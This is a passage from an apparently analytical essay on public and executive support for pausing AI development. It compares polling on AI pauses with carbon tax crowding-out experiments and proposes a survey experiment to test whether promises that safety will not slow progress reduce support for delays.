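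Support for a local ban on data centres was also lower when the alternative included safeguards. The ban was worded the same way both times, but 57 per cent chose it over data centres with no AI rules and 38 per cent chose it over data centres with safeguards.

The 42-point drop in support for a ban on stronger AI is much larger than any drop in the carbon tax experiments, but it is weaker evidence of crowding out because voters could choose only one option from each pair. Someone who liked standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would pick the ban in the first question and standards in the second, without thinking any worse of the ban. In the carbon tax experiments, people could have both policies and still dropped the tax.

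Voters in the survey also did not seem to have turned against stopping. When the question offered no rival policy, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, which amounts to a conditional pause. If everyone answered both questions, at least 61 per cent of voters accepted this condition without choosing a ban over standards.

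The AI Policy Institute campaigns on the subject it polls about, and it recruited voters from online panels that anyone can join. It randomly split its sample for some questions but does not say whether it did so for these pairs. It also did not present mandatory standards as painless, so some voters may have chosen the standards partly because they expected them to slow AI down.

### What the public thinks about slowing down

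Pollsters find large majorities for a pause when they describe it favourably and mention no alternative. In the summer of 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about a proposal, which it attributed to some experts, for a "temporary pause" on building AI that can do most tasks better than people. The pause would last until regulation was stronger. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 per cent were in favour, 16 per cent opposed and 17 per cent unsure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until safety was proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development.

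Public opinion about the speed of AI looks stable. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent were content with the pace and 2 per cent wanted it faster. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) followed in October. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the AP-NORC figures as 64 per cent too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay on pacing came out between the two polls. The pollsters worded their options differently, so comparing the polls could miss a small change, but the calls to slow down evidently did not transform opinion.

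Many of these people want something less than a halt. In a September headline, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A politician could cite polls to show either that the public wants a pause or that it doesn't, depending on whether the question offered a middle option.

Being open about delay seems to reduce support for AI safety rules less than being open about the price of carbon reduced support for climate policy. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February. They generally supported rules for safety and data security even when told that such rules would slow development or could lose America its lead. In Britain, *UK Compass* reports that people chose safety over economic opportunity in all six trade-offs they were given.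 These covered issues such as child safety and independent oversight, but none was about a pause.

These surveys didn't test different wordings, so they don't show how much mentioning delay reduced support. The loss was probably small, because a slower AI industry mostly reduces other people's income, whereas a carbon tax raises a voter's own bills. Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and they might count a delay as a benefit. Telling such people that safety will not slow AI would do little to reassure them, and could even make the safety measure less attractive.

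If so, a promise that safety will not slow AI progress would affect investors, managers and ministers who want fast progress more than it affects the public, because they have the most to gain from the reassurance. Pollsters seldom question these groups separately.

### From voters to executives

Crowding out could be stronger or weaker for an executive deciding on a training run than for a participant in a carbon tax experiment. A pause would cost the executive's company real money within weeks, so the executive should be more tempted to believe in a painless substitute. The results for policy-school alumni show that policy training does not remove that temptation. The executive may also have personally promised that safety would not slow progress, whereas the participants only learned that a nudge was available and had no reputation to protect.

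An executive considering a pause, however, has usually seen an alarming test result. This situation resembles the last carbon tax experiment, in which people supported the tax again after learning how little the nudge would do. If the comparison holds, a painless measure would do the most harm earlier, when managers are choosing tests and safeguards and still believe the painless ones will be enough. By the time a dangerous result arrives, much of this false hope should be gone, but a missing safeguard would still take months to build.

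Executives also have to fear that rivals would profit from a pause, a concern that participants in the nudge experiments did not have about the tax. The findings therefore apply more easily to voters and legislators considering a law that would cover every company. Even for such a law, an 8-point fall in support would matter only if support was close to the level politicians needed.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly divide people into three groups, telling the first that a new safety test will never delay AI, the second that it will cause no delay itself but may lead to one, and the third only what the test does. Everyone would see the same evidence that a model is dangerous and say whether they would support a six-week delay, with other safeguards also available. If about 67 per cent of the third group supported the delay, the researchers would need roughly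 570 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point fall. The total would be about half the number of people who took part in the Social Change Lab trial.

To learn about companies, researchers would have to repeat the exercise with people who manage products or assess risks for a living. Half of the participants could sign, in their own name, an announcement that safety will not delay the next release, and receive the test results a week later. Few chief executives of frontier developers would volunteer, but their former colleagues, their investors and managers in other industries might.
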